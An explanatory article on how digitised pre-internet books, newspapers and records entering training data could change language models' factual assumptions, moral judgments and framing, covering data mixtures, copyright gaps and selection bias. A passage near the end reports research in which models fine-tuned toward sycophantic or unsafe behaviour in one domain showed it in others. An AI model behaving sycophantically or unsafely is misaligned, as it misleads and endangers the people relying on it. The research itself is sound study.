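# How digitised pre-internet archives could change the values and factual assumptions of language models

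## What are pre-internet archives, and what could they change in a model?

Pre-internet archives are written records that existed only on paper or film before the web, including books, newspapers, government and court files, letters and diaries. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have learned mainly from web pages, few of which are more than three decades old. Libraries, governments and AI companies are now scanning the older records and adding the text to the data new models learn from. People who wrote in 1850 or 1920 often had different beliefs about the world, and about right and wrong, from people who write online today, so the added text could change what a model states as fact and what it approves or condemns.

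In 1936 Gallup, the American polling company, asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money in business or industry if her husband could support her. Eighteen per cent approved and 72% disapproved. (*Gallups galore*, a selection from the company's collected polls, gives a shorter wording from November 1936, with 18% answering yes and 82% no, so figures for the opposition vary.) By 1969 approval had reached 55%, and when YouGov asked again in October 2025 it was 88%. If someone asks a chatbot today whether to take a job that her household does not strictly need, the answer will depend on patterns in the training text, and text from 1936 favours a different answer from text from 2025.

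In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned the 1936 question into an unfinished sentence that a model had to complete with a judgment and a reason. They did the same for eleven other contested matters, including contraception, capital punishment and the spanking of children. They gave all twelve to talkie, a model whose training text dates from before 1931, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models gave opposite judgments on ten. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers chose contested items, some of them because public opinion had moved so far, and because the models also differ in size and in how their developers trained them. In addition, GPT-5.5's answers favoured neither side in 94 of 300 initial trials, and the researchers had to restrict it to two options.

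### Paper, scans and usable text

An old record can be missing from a model's training data for different reasons. Often nobody has digitised it. The US National Archives (2026) counts 13.5 billion pieces of paper in its permanent holdings and about 500 million digitised pages in its catalogue, which is fewer than four pages for every hundred pieces. According to the Archives' *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan*, readers can see most of the non-electronic holdings only by visiting or ordering copies.

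Other records exist as scans but not as text that a model could learn from. Optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of page images into machine-readable text, works poorly on narrow columns, decorative headings and worn type, so the results are worst for newspapers. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2026) reports that the extracted text of many newspaper collections is useful mainly for rough keyword searches, which help people find the page images to read. In one of the paper's examples, a conventional OCR program turned an advertisement for storage rooms into "Ste age Revs s may he found". A newer program, which combines image recognition with a language model, restored the line, partly by guessing the missing letters.

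OCR errors slow learning considerably. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compares models trained on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. With the same amount of computing, models trained on raw OCR reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. An archive may therefore be online for years before its text is clean enough to have much effect on a model.

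Some text was already machine-readable but missing from training corpora. Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006, and the text stayed in a Google system from which the library could retrieve it. Nearly a million of the volumes came out as a training dataset only in 2025, in *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025). Such material overlaps little with what models already had. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) compared their open training corpus, much of which comes from libraries, with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb, a collection of web text, and found that fewer than 2% of the pages overlapped.

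### From text to assistant

Developers count training text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. The count depends on the program that splits the text. Cargnelutti and colleagues used five such programs on the same Harvard scans and got totals between 248 billion and 311 billion tokens.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the first half of an editorial about working wives, a base model will write a second half with the opinions and tone that its training text makes most likely.

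Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and judgments about which answers are better. These can come from a different period than the text the base model was trained on. To keep modern influences out of talkie, Levine and colleagues drew their first example conversations from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used a modern model, Claude, to grade the answers, and an early version of talkie wrote in listicles after that stage.

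The data mixture is the set of sources in a training corpus together with the share of training tokens that each one supplies. A list of sources without the shares can mislead. For a model that stops at 1913, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, combined books with parliamentary debates, scientific papers, pamphlets and trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. That sounds varied, yet the Harvard books supply 97.7% of the tokens and the trials 0.07%. Common Corpus, which holds about two trillion tokens, has a more even mixture:

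| Collection in Common Corpus | What it holds | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | Public-domain books and newspapers | 44.3% |
| Open Government | Legal, financial and administrative documents | 20.4% |
| Open Code | Computer programs | 14.2% |
| Open Science | Scientific papers and theses | 14.1% |
| Open Web | Wikipedia, question-and-answer forums, video transcripts | 3.7% |
| Open Semantic | Entries from the Wikidata database, rewritten as sentences | 3.4% |

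### Corpus era and knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text stops. It is a poor guide to the corpus era, the period in which people wrote that text. Common Corpus contains American company reports from as late as 2024, so a model trained on all of it would have a 2024 cutoff. But over two fifths of its tokens come from the Open Culture collection, which Langlais and colleagues describe as books and periodicals at least 80 years old, many of them from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. At least 60% of the Harvard volumes date from between 1820 and 1920, so adding them to a corpus would make its era earlier without changing the cutoff.

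Luo and colleagues point out that modern models' reported and effective training cutoffs differ. Historical models, which developers train from scratch on text meant to come only from before a chosen date, have a related problem called temporal leakage. Later text slips into the training data, for instance through a modern introduction to an old book. An early version of talkie could name the American president of 1936, six years after its training text should have ended.

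Text about the past is also different from text written in the past. A 2020 encyclopedia article on wives' employment in the 1930s is modern text. Its author reports the opposition to working wives but probably does not share it, whereas the writer of a 1936 editorial against them is trying to persuade the reader. Models trained on the web have already learned from many such encyclopedia articles, and archives would add a large number of the editorials.

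### Factual priors, model values and moral framing

Old text could change several distinct things about a model's answers, including its factual priors. A factual prior is what a model treats as true or likely when the prompt does not settle the matter, such as whether cigarettes cause lung cancer. Gallup once polled Americans on that question, and Yakura and colleagues excluded it from their moral items because a shift in the answers would reflect medical knowledge, not morality. A model trained only on text from before 1930 would presumably give the link a low probability, whatever its moral judgement of smoking.

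Model values are the moral and political judgments that a model gives consistently across prompts, without any implication of inner experience. Approval of a wife having a paid job would count if it persisted when the prompt was reworded. A single answer is weak evidence of a model's values. Yakura and colleagues drew 25 completions for each sentence, and talkie's completions on euthanasia and on spanking included both approval and disapproval.

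Moral framing is the set of terms a model uses to describe an issue, such as duty, rights, honour or harm, as distinct from its verdict. In the completions that Yakura and colleagues selected, talkie called the death penalty for murder "justifiable" on the grounds that no punishment is too severe for so dreadful a crime, and spanking a misbehaving child "justifiable" on the grounds that it prevents worse behaviour. Both completions give the same verdict, but the first justifies it by what the offender deserves and the second by what the punishment achieves.

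Any one of the three can change without the others. Some invented answers about the working wife illustrate this. If a model raises its estimate of how many men lose their jobs when wives go out to work, but still approves of her job because the choice is hers, only its factual prior has changed. If it approves just as firmly, but because honest work is a virtue rather than because she has a right to choose, only the framing has changed. And a model could go from approval to disapproval while still arguing from the good of the household. Yakura and colleagues had to make a similar separation when they asked people to guess talkie's answers. They gave five points for a guess with the right verdict and the right reason, and three for one with the right verdict but the wrong reason.

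The three often occur together. Talkie completed a sentence about marriage between a man and a woman of different races with the word "unsuccessful", and its explanation was that racial differences are hostile to harmony in marriage. The completion is worded as a prediction, but it also condemns such marriages. A researcher who recorded only the verdict would not see that it rested on a factual assumption.

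### Two expectations

Knowing a period's views is separate from holding them, which gives some support to the expectation that old text teaches a model about the past without changing its own judgments. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models represent the past. On its knowledge questions, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2 and Kimi K3, another current model, scored 94.4. Talkie's base model scored 20.3. So modern models have the most knowledge of the past, far more than Talkie, which differed from GPT-5.5 on ten of twelve moral questions.

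Yakura and colleagues offer a human parallel. They randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5, and asked them before and after how much people of various periods valued being kind, honest and good. Among those who used talkie, the average rating for people of a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Their rating of people today did not change, and there was little sign that they had reconsidered their own values. The parallel is weak, though, because the participants were adults with settled views in a session of about twenty minutes, while a model in pretraining has no settled views.

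Others expect old text to pull a model's judgments towards the past. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the text it is given, including the arguments, so a model trained on more editorials against working wives is more likely to continue a text with such arguments. Langlais and colleagues expect models trained on unfiltered public-domain books and periodicals to reproduce harmful language, so they built a filter. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn users of the Harvard dataset about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the books. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models, trained only on text from before 1918, that reproduced the prejudices of the period along with its language.

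Most of this is warning rather than measurement, and the Polish models had no modern text to offset the old. That leaves open what happens when archives supply only a fraction of the tokens and post-training follows. Researchers also started studying the question late. In 2024, *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues) noted that much less was known about the risks of historical text than about those of web text, and that an existing toxicity classifier built for web text performed very poorly on the older material. The two expectations could also each be partly right, since an archive might shift a model's factual priors without changing its values.

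They disagree about whether old text only adds to a model's knowledge of the past or also changes its values. Suppose a developer adds a large archive to a model's training data, then asks the new model what most Americans in 1936 thought of a married woman taking a job and, without mentioning a date, whether a married woman should take one. If the archive only adds knowledge, the answer about 1936 will improve and the undated answer will stay the same. If it also changes the model's values, approval in the undated answer will weaken, or the reasons given will shift from her rights towards her duties.

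## Which archives are entering training data, and whose words do they hold?

The text that libraries have opened to AI developers comes mostly from books and newspapers printed before 1931, in English and a few other European languages. AI companies are also buying and scanning printed books, most of which seem to date from after 1970. The two sources add different people's views, and neither has much from the four decades in between.

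### The Harvard books

The Institutional Data Initiative, a group at Harvard Law School Library, released Institutional Books 1.0 in June 2025, with money from Microsoft and OpenAI. It contains 983,004 volumes and about 242 billion tokens. One of the earliest works, according to infoDOCKET's *AI Chatbots Need More Books to Learn From* (2025), is a Korean painter's handwritten thoughts from the 1400s about growing flowers and trees. Very little else in the collection is that old. Cargnelutti and colleagues counted volumes by decade for all 1,075,899 records in Harvard's part of the Google scanning project, of which they consider the released books largely representative. Grouped into longer periods, their counts are as follows:

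| Period of publication | Volumes | Share of dated volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1800 | 14,116 | 1.9% |
| 1800–1849 | 106,704 | 14.6% |
| 1850–1899 | 363,764 | 49.9% |
| 1900–1929 | 220,676 | 30.2% |
| 1930 and later | 24,344 | 3.3% |

About a third of the records had no usable date, partly because the count left out periodicals. Among the rest, the 1900s have the most volumes, with 131,338. The 1920s have only 22,601 and the 1930s 4,960, although publishing had hardly declined. When Google began scanning at Harvard in 2006, American copyright could still cover anything published after 1922. Fewer than 2% of the records have a known copyright, so Harvard and Google probably didn't scan most later books. The range of dates in the collection therefore depends on the copyright cutoff when scanning began as well as the current one.

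English accounts for 43.8% of the tokens, German for 17.3% and French for 14.0%. Latin comes fifth, with 7.7 billion tokens, more than twice as many as Chinese, Japanese and Arabic combined. The catalogue lists more books in Icelandic (2,340) than in Japanese (1,850). These figures give a fair idea of what a New England university thought worth collecting, but they count books and tokens by language, not by place, and some of the English books must come from Calcutta or Cape Town.

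Cargnelutti and colleagues trained a small model to sort the volumes by subject, using their catalogue entries. It put 23.8% under language and literature, 12.9% under law, 11.6% under philosophy, psychology and religion, and 11.2% under science. No librarian has checked the results volume by volume, but the most common subject heading in the original catalogue is for law reports and digests, which suggests that judges wrote a good deal of this text. Clergymen, professors and men of letters presumably wrote much of the rest.

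Developers are already training models on the Harvard books. *Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaned version of 217 billion tokens and names three models trained on the original release. Two are historical models, talkie and the one whose training text stops at 1913. The third, K2-V2, is a modern model. Its developers used the books in mid-training, a further stage of next-token training between pretraining and post-training. *K2-V2* (2025) explains that this stage was meant to improve reasoning and extend the length of text the model can handle. The developers used the books as a source of long documents, but this also exposed the model to the views in them.

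### Newspapers, public records and national libraries

Boston Public Library and the same Harvard group released a newspaper dataset in the late summer of 2026. It covers 1,473,635 page scans from 1795 to 1930 and holds 16.3 billion tokens, about a fifteenth of the Harvard total. Cargnelutti and colleagues split the pages into 83 million segments and sorted them by type. About a third of the tokens come from advertisements, so the training data for a model that uses the whole dataset will include a very large number of paid claims. Some of these are presumably false medical claims, such as that a tonic cures consumption.

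The newspapers are also far more local than the books. A name-finding program, whose output the researchers call experimental, found "Boston" 8.7 million times, "New York" 4.2 million times and "Washington" 3 million times. Among the names it classed as people, "God" ranked third, after "Smith" and "Brown". English accounts for 97.6% of the segments. Most of the others are in Yiddish, German, Swedish or French, and came from papers that immigrants in Boston published for one another. Yiddish is the most common of these, with nearly a million segments, and it is hard to think of another open source with so much Yiddish journalism.

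Libraries are also releasing official records, on a smaller scale. Kim and Powell, of the University of Michigan Library, describe datasets of the university's Board of Regents proceedings, with more than 55,000 scanned pages from 71 volumes. Minutes like these record the words of the people who ran an institution, and mention its students, cleaners and cooks only when the board had a reason to discuss them.

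HathiTrust, a nonprofit that stores scanned books for libraries, has 19 million volumes, roughly twenty times as many as the Harvard release, but it is opening them to a narrower group of users. In August 2026, *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books* (Vautour, 2026) announced a five-year, $5 million grant to open the volumes to noncommercial AI uses, including building specialised language models. Under those terms, the books should reach university models well before any commercial chatbot, if they ever reach one.

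National libraries are the main holders in Europe. Large newspaper collections are already online through Europeana and Gallica, the French national library's portal. In 2026 a working group of the Conference of European National Libraries surveyed the libraries' text datasets and AI models. *Text Datasets and AI Models in European National Libraries* (Lu, Ridge and Moreux, 2026) presents the early results, released in September. Some European library text has entered open corpora by other routes. The public-domain books and newspapers in Common Corpus total nearly 900 billion tokens, more than three times the Harvard total.

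### Books that companies buy and scan

The fullest account of commercial book buying is in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit three authors brought against Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Early in 2024 Anthropic recruited Tom Turvey, who had led partnerships at Google's scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". He wrote to some publishers about licences, let those conversations lapse, and then approached distributors and retailers. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Audible's *The quest to ‘destructively scan’ all the world’s books*, an episode based on court filings, gives the code name as Project Panama and puts the spending at tens of millions of dollars.

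The court considered three acts separately, and the differences matter for what other companies may do.

- Training a model on the books was fair use, a copying that American copyright law permits without the owner's consent, because the court found the purpose highly transformative.
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use for another reason. Each digital copy took the place of a paper one, and Anthropic neither multiplied the copies nor passed them on.
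- Keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million such copies.

Landymore reports in *Low Quality Internet Speak* that the company later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. The ruling came from one district judge, so other courts can disagree. For now, though, a developer in the United States has some legal backing for buying a used copy of a copyrighted book and training on it without asking the author.

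More reports of similar buying appeared in the summer of 2026. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* described an offer by ISBNdb, which runs a book database, to source printed books for AI developers. Its main selling point was that the books contain no AI-written text. Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, adds that the lots ranged from 1,000 to a million books from before 2022, and that one bookseller's weekly sales had risen from about 20 books to hundreds since April. ISBNdb withdrew the offer nine days after the first report. It told 404 Media that it had only been testing the market and had never bought, scanned or sold a book for AI training.

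404 Media hid a tracking device in a shipment of books and traced it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas (*We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*). Workers there said they only receive printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. 404 Media concludes that the scans are training data. Amazon had not confirmed this when Pereira wrote about the case in August (*Amazon Caught Destroying Rare Books to Feed AI*, 2026).

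The "old" books in these reports can be recent. ISBNdb's offer used the word for anything printed before AI-written text became common, which includes a textbook from 2021. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam or phishing'* (Sataua, 2026) describes an order from a buyer called 2077AI for 3,001 titles, to be shipped to China. Most were academic books from 2020 and 2021 on subjects such as business, public policy and medicine. The buyer never said what the books were for. An Anthropic spokesperson told Sataua that the company buys through ordinary commercial markets and that none of its programmes acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books.

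Buying by ISBN, the serial number in a book's barcode, would also favour recent books. FlowingData quotes a passage from the Amazon investigation in which workers scan each book's ISBN and a bookseller says the very large orders never included rare books without ISBNs. The numbering system began in 1970 (List, 2026, *AI Book Scanning*), so a buyer who works through a list of ISBNs will get books printed since then. Anthropic's purchases may have been broader, since the court record does not tie them to such a list.

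### How large a share could this be?

Whether an archive affects a model depends partly on how much text it adds. Suppose a developer adds an archive of *A* tokens to 15 trillion tokens of other text and trains the model on the archive *n* times. The archive then makes up *nA* / (15 trillion + *nA*) of the training tokens. Developers do repeat text they consider good, so the table gives this share for one pass through the archive and for four.

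| Archive added to 15 trillion other tokens | Read once | Read four times |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard books, all languages (242 billion) | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Harvard books, English text only (106 billion) | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Boston newspapers (16.3 billion) | 0.1% | 0.4% |

With 30 trillion tokens of other text, these shares would be about half as large. But a developer who saves the books for mid-training, as K2-V2's developers did, concentrates them in a stage that is usually much shorter than the main run, so their share of that stage could be much higher than their overall share.

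Bought books could easily match the Harvard collection in size. The Harvard volumes average nearly 250,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens each, two million modern books would come to 200 billion tokens. But a company doesn't have to use every book it scans. In *Bartz*, the District Court found that Anthropic had put different subsets of its scanned books in the data mixtures for two models, and that each subset was only a fraction of the whole. The actual shares were not made public. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the composition of various data mixtures, then took it back.

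### What happens to a text on the way

In a hypothetical example of this selection, a Boston newspaper prints an editorial in 1925 against married women taking paid work, and a married woman who works in a shoe factory writes a reply.

If a factory worker writes a reply to a newspaper editorial, the editor may decline to print it, and the public never sees it. She might put the same thoughts in a letter to her sister, but that letter survives only if the family keeps it, and it reaches a library only if somebody offers it and a librarian accepts. The editorial exists in thousands of copies, and the city library routinely keeps the newspaper. One side of the argument therefore has a large advantage from its social position before anything is digitised. Newspaper owners and editors, professors, judges and ministers of religion could get their opinions into print far more easily than factory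 workers could.

The Harvard collection was built for scholars, so cheap novels, trade-union leaflets and household advice were probably less likely to enter it than their readership would suggest. Cargnelutti and colleagues say in their notes on the data that collecting is not always a neutral act, and that nobody assembled these books to give a balanced view of any topic.

Scanning fragile historic documents at Boston Public Library means handling each item, and WBHM's *Boston Public Library aims to increase access to a vast historic archive* gives the speed as 300 to 400 pages an hour. At that rate, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 500 to 650 years to scan the 394 million pages of the Harvard collection. Libraries must therefore choose what to scan first, and a handwritten letter between two sisters is unlikely to be an early choice. The Boston project's first target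 was 5,000 documents.

Turning the scans into text also costs money. Cargnelutti and colleagues estimated that transcribing the Boston newspapers with the most capable commercial models would have cost between $250,000 and $800,000. They used a small model on their own machines instead, and published their programs so that other libraries can do the same. Libraries should then be able to afford to transcribe more newspapers, including ones from smaller places.

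Copyright is the next filter. The public release of the Harvard records left out 16,902 that were known to be in copyright and another 75,353 whose copyright status was unknown. The 1925 editorial passes this test, but it would probably have failed if the same newspaper had printed it in 1936.

The developer makes the last choices about what to include. Lowry-Duda and colleagues complain that the usual cleaning programs, written for web pages, often keep only English and discard near-duplicate passages, title pages and footnotes. An English-only rule removes half the text of the Harvard books. According to the court, Anthropic's engineers considered a book's language, its subject and whether its author was famous, and the company came to value well-organised facts and the kind of writing "an editor would approve of". That standard again favours the editorial over a factory worker's unpolished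 letter, if the letter survived the earlier stages of selection.

### The missing decades

American copyright typically lasts 95 years, according to infoDOCKET, so the public domain now extends through 1930 and advances by one year each January. Microsoft lawyer Burton Davis says in The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* (2025) that public-domain data is the prudent place to start because it is less controversial than work still under copyright.

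A newspaper editorial from 1936, the year of Gallup's question about working wives, will enter the public domain in 2032. Some later material is already free of copyright. The US government's own publications have none, and many American works from before 1964 lost theirs because the owners did not renew it. But a library has to check the copyright of each title, and little of this material is included. Only 3.3% of the dated Harvard volumes are from 1930 or later. Material can also be digitised and still be left out. In September 2026 Digital Commonwealth (2026), the online repository that hosts the Boston newspapers, added 273 issues of the *Boston Herald* from 1937 and 1938. Anyone can read them, but all were published too recently for the dataset the library announced that month.

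Bought books fill the gap unevenly. Buyers who go by ISBN get plenty of text from the 1970s onwards, but from 1931 to 1969 they get only what publishers have since reprinted. They miss, for example, a novel that was widely read in 1936 but went out of print before the 1970s. A later generation chose what to reprint, and it would tend to favour authors whose opinions it still found acceptable. A model trained on these reprints could easily overestimate how modern the views of educated people were in the 1930s.

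Attitudes to working wives illustrate what is lost in the gap. Approval in Gallup's polls rose from a small minority in 1936 to a majority in 1969, and those dates almost exactly match the start and end of the gap. The open archives hold text from when disapproval was normal, while the bought books come from a time when it was already a minority view. Writing by the people who were changing their minds is scarce, and so is the record of the reasons they gave each other. Web pages about the period cover some of this, but they were written by later authors.

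The gap is only partial. Publishers and newspaper owners can license their archives to AI companies, and a company that buys used books in bulk will get some from the 1950s, even if it isn't looking for them.

### How far do the archives represent their time?

Even for the years they cover well, the archives are a poor guide to what most people thought. In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (2015), Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds argued that Google's scanned books resemble a library with one copy of each book, so a prolific author whom hardly anyone read can affect the corpus more than the author of a single bestseller. They also showed that scientific writing takes up a growing share of the corpus through the twentieth century, so some changes in vocabulary that look like changes in the culture come from this shift. The Harvard books came out of the same scanning programme, and the point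 about prolific authors applies to them almost unchanged.

Cargnelutti and colleagues found 41,366 volumes in the collection that nearly repeat another volume, many of them presumably later editions of successful books. They flagged these duplicates but left them in. Keeping them gives popular works slightly more weight in training, but developers normally remove duplicates, which leaves one copy of each work.

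Researchers have a better way to check how representative newspaper collections are. *Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) uses Victorian press directories, in which the trade listed each British title with its place, price and politics. Researchers can use these lists to compare the papers that libraries have digitised with all the papers that existed. We can only guess at the Boston dataset's political slant until someone checks it against similar American directories, which survive. The same check could show whether the dataset leans towards the more expensive papers.

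None of this shows what people who never published thought. Opinion polls partly do, but regular polling on scientific samples began only in the mid-1930s, so for almost all of the period that the Harvard books and Boston newspapers cover, there is no survey to compare them with. If the people who wrote the 1880s books mostly disapproved of something, a reader cannot tell whether the wider public did too, or only the class of people who wrote books.

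### Which way the mixture moves

The library collections shift a corpus towards the decades around 1900, while the bought books shift it towards the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. The bought books are still a little older than much of the web, though the difference in values is likely to be small. An AI company that announces it has added a million "old books" could therefore have shifted the corpus by twenty years or by 120. Readers could tell which if the company gave the publication dates.

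The open collections over-represent Western Europe and the north-eastern United States. Their text about Africa or India is mostly in European languages, and much of it must have been written by officials, missionaries and travellers. Adding this text to training data gives a model more material about those places but little by the people who lived there, and could make colonial descriptions of them seem more normal. Scanning archives in other regions would do more to correct this than further scanning in Boston or Paris, because libraries there seldom acquired the missing authors' work.

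The effect on politics and morals is harder to state, because the average view and the range of views can move in different directions. The average author of 1890 held very different views on race and the position of women from the average author today, so enough nineteenth-century text should shift the average towards those older views. The purchased books probably shift it the other way, if at all, because recent academic titles on education and public policy mostly add more of what educated people already write online.

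These archives may well widen the range of views in training data. Nineteenth-century authors disagreed widely, and an academic library is likely to have John Stuart Mill's case for the equality of the sexes along with the replies to it. More than 120,000 of the Harvard volumes deal with religion, philosophy or psychology. They include traditions of moral argument, such as Catholic and Calvinist theology, that recent web pages describe mainly from the outside. Over half of the Harvard text is not in English, and the Yiddish papers in Boston carried the arguments of newly arrived immigrants at a time when much of the English-language press wrote about immigrants as a problem. Filtering for English would remove those arguments and the rest of the non-English text while keeping the articles that treated immigrants as a problem.

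## How can a small share of old text change a model's answers?

The Harvard books make up about 1.6% of a large training corpus, which is probably too little to matter for most prompts. But when a prompt resembles the books much more than it resembles the web, the answer can come largely from the books. Simple probability theory shows how large this effect could be.

### The ideal case

Suppose a corpus has only two sources, an archive and the web. Someone draws a passage from it at random, shows the opening words and asks what comes next. The best guess combines what usually follows those words in the archive with what usually follows them on the web, and gives more weight to the source that the passage more probably came from. Pretraining pushes a model towards the same weighted average, because the training penalty is lowest when the model gives each continuation the probability with which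 it really occurs. For any number of sources, the formula is:

p(y|x) = Σₖ rₖ(x) pₖ(y|x), where rₖ(x) = wₖ pₖ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(x)

- x is the prompt and y is a possible answer. The letters k and j stand for sources, and Σ means a sum over all of them.
- wₖ is the share of training tokens that source k supplies.
- pₖ(x) is the probability of the prompt's wording in source k.
- pₖ(y|x) is the probability that y follows the prompt in source k.
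- rₖ(x) is the probability that the prompt came from source k, judging by its wording. It is the weight of that source in the answer.
- p(y|x) is the probability that the model answers y.

The top of the fraction is the chance of drawing source k and finding the prompt there. Dividing by the total for all sources makes the weights add up to one. The resulting formula is Bayes's rule. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses the same reasoning to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Like the formula here, it assumes that the model fits its training text exactly.

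Suppose a model is asked whether a married woman should have a paid job if her household does not need the money. In this invented example, the archive supplies 2% of the training tokens, and the older answer, no, follows the question 90% of the time in the archive and 10% of the time on the web. If the question's wording is equally likely in both sources, the archive's weight in the answer equals its 2% share, and the probability of a no is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.6%. If the wording is 1,000 times more likely in the archive, the archive's weight rises to 20 / (20 + 0.98), or about 95%, and the probability of a no rises to about 86%.

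| Wording of the prompt | Weight of the archive | Probability of the older answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times likelier on the web | 0.002% | 10.0% |
| Equally likely in both | 2% | 11.6% |
| 49 times likelier in the archive | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 times likelier in the archive | 95.3% | 86.3% |

### Wording, thin subjects and repetition

Small cues in a prompt can multiply to a factor of 1,000. If a prompt contains ten independent cues, each twice as common in the archive as on the web, the combined factor is 1,024. Real cues overlap, so it would take more than ten, but a long letter in the style of 1890 has plenty. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to go back to work after having a baby is using the vocabulary of the web, so the archive should hardly affect the answer. The effect of an archive could therefore look larger in a test that takes its questions from a 1936 poll than in ordinary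 use.

The language of a prompt is an especially strong cue. Harvard's Latin books are a tiny part of a large corpus, but they may well supply much of its Latin. The same goes for the Yiddish newspapers from Boston.

A small source can also dominate a subject that the rest of the corpus barely covers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a large multilingual web corpus, for passages matching media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, and in up to 24% of those that mention political leaders or institutions. If an archive made up the same shares of a corpus, and its answers differed from the web's as in the example above, the older answer would have a probability of 11.3% on an average subject and 29.2% on the archive's strongest subject. For the open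 library collections, the strongest subjects might include nineteenth-century theology, obsolete medical treatments and the local affairs of Boston.

Repeating a source more often than the rest of the corpus raises its share of the training text. The developers of Lucie-7B, a French and English model, trained it twice on 5.75 billion tokens from Persée, a French online platform. According to Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, this text made up about 0.25% of the raw corpus but 0.37% of the tokens processed in training. The share did not double because the developers repeated other sources as well. Repeating every source equally leaves the shares unchanged, as when Luo and colleagues trained the model that stops at 1913 on their whole corpus 2.59 times.

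How much the extra passes matter depends on the prompt. With the example's answer rates, training on the Harvard books four times instead of once would raise the older answer's share from 11.3% to 14.9% for a neutrally worded prompt. For a prompt 50 times more likely in the books than elsewhere, the share would rise from about 46% to 71%.

### Where real models depart from the formula

A model has limited capacity, so it may not learn a small source at all. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace or employer. A model with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it learns) recalled almost nothing when biographies made up a quarter of the text or less. Recall began to improve steadily only above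 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, the model still recalled almost none of the biographies after going through each one about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues argue that a small model reduces its total penalty more by using its capacity on the web text. The critical share falls as models grow, so the thresholds for a 70-million-parameter model do not apply to a commercial one. Those thresholds are also for arbitrary facts, which a model has to store separately. An attitude that thousands of editorials share takes up much less capacity per document, so its threshold is presumably lower. An archive could then shift a model's attitudes even if the model learned few of its facts. Gu and colleagues also found that models memorised more when they trained on a random subset of the biographies at the same overall share, because each fact came up more often. A developer who wants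 a model to learn an archive's facts might therefore do better to use fewer books and repeat them more.

The order of training also matters, and the formula doesn't include it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the next word was in the past tense. The year at which "was" gives way to "is" or "will" is the model's implied current year. Across 13 base models, this year was within about ten months of the pretraining cutoff on average. In two OLMo 2 models, developed by the Allen Institute for AI, it stayed fairly stable during the long first stage of pretraining, then rose by two years when the developers switched to a smaller, curated mixture. Simple counts of years and verb tenses in the text of each stage moved in the same direction. An archive in a short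 final stage may therefore have more influence than its share of the whole corpus suggests.

The formula also treats each source as if it had its own predictor, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one source can therefore change answers to prompts that look nothing like it. Waight and colleagues trained an existing model further on Chinese state media and found that this affected its answers in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems. In the ideal case, the Chinese text would have had almost no weight in answering a prompt in another language.

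Behaviour can also spread between subjects. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on examples of unsafe or sycophantic behaviour in one domain. How often a model showed the behaviour in that domain closely predicted how often it did so in others. The relationship also held for models left out when estimating it, although much better for sycophancy (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect prediction) than for unsafe behaviour (0.67). By analogy, editorials against working wives might affect a model's answers about girls' education, even if none of them mentions schools. The analogy is imperfect because fine-tuning examples show how the assistant itself should respond, while an editorial in a pretraining corpus is one writer's view among millions.

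### Missing dates

A model has to learn which text is old to keep old answers for old prompts, and training text often lacks a date. The model whose training text stops at 1913 takes in at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so only about one stretch in thirty of an average Harvard volume would contain the title page. Developers often remove the title page anyway. Luo and colleagues deleted publishers' addresses and similar lines to keep out later information. *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes a small model whose developers cut the first 200 lines of every public-domain book, about three pages, because copyright notices and contents lists seemed to add nothing.

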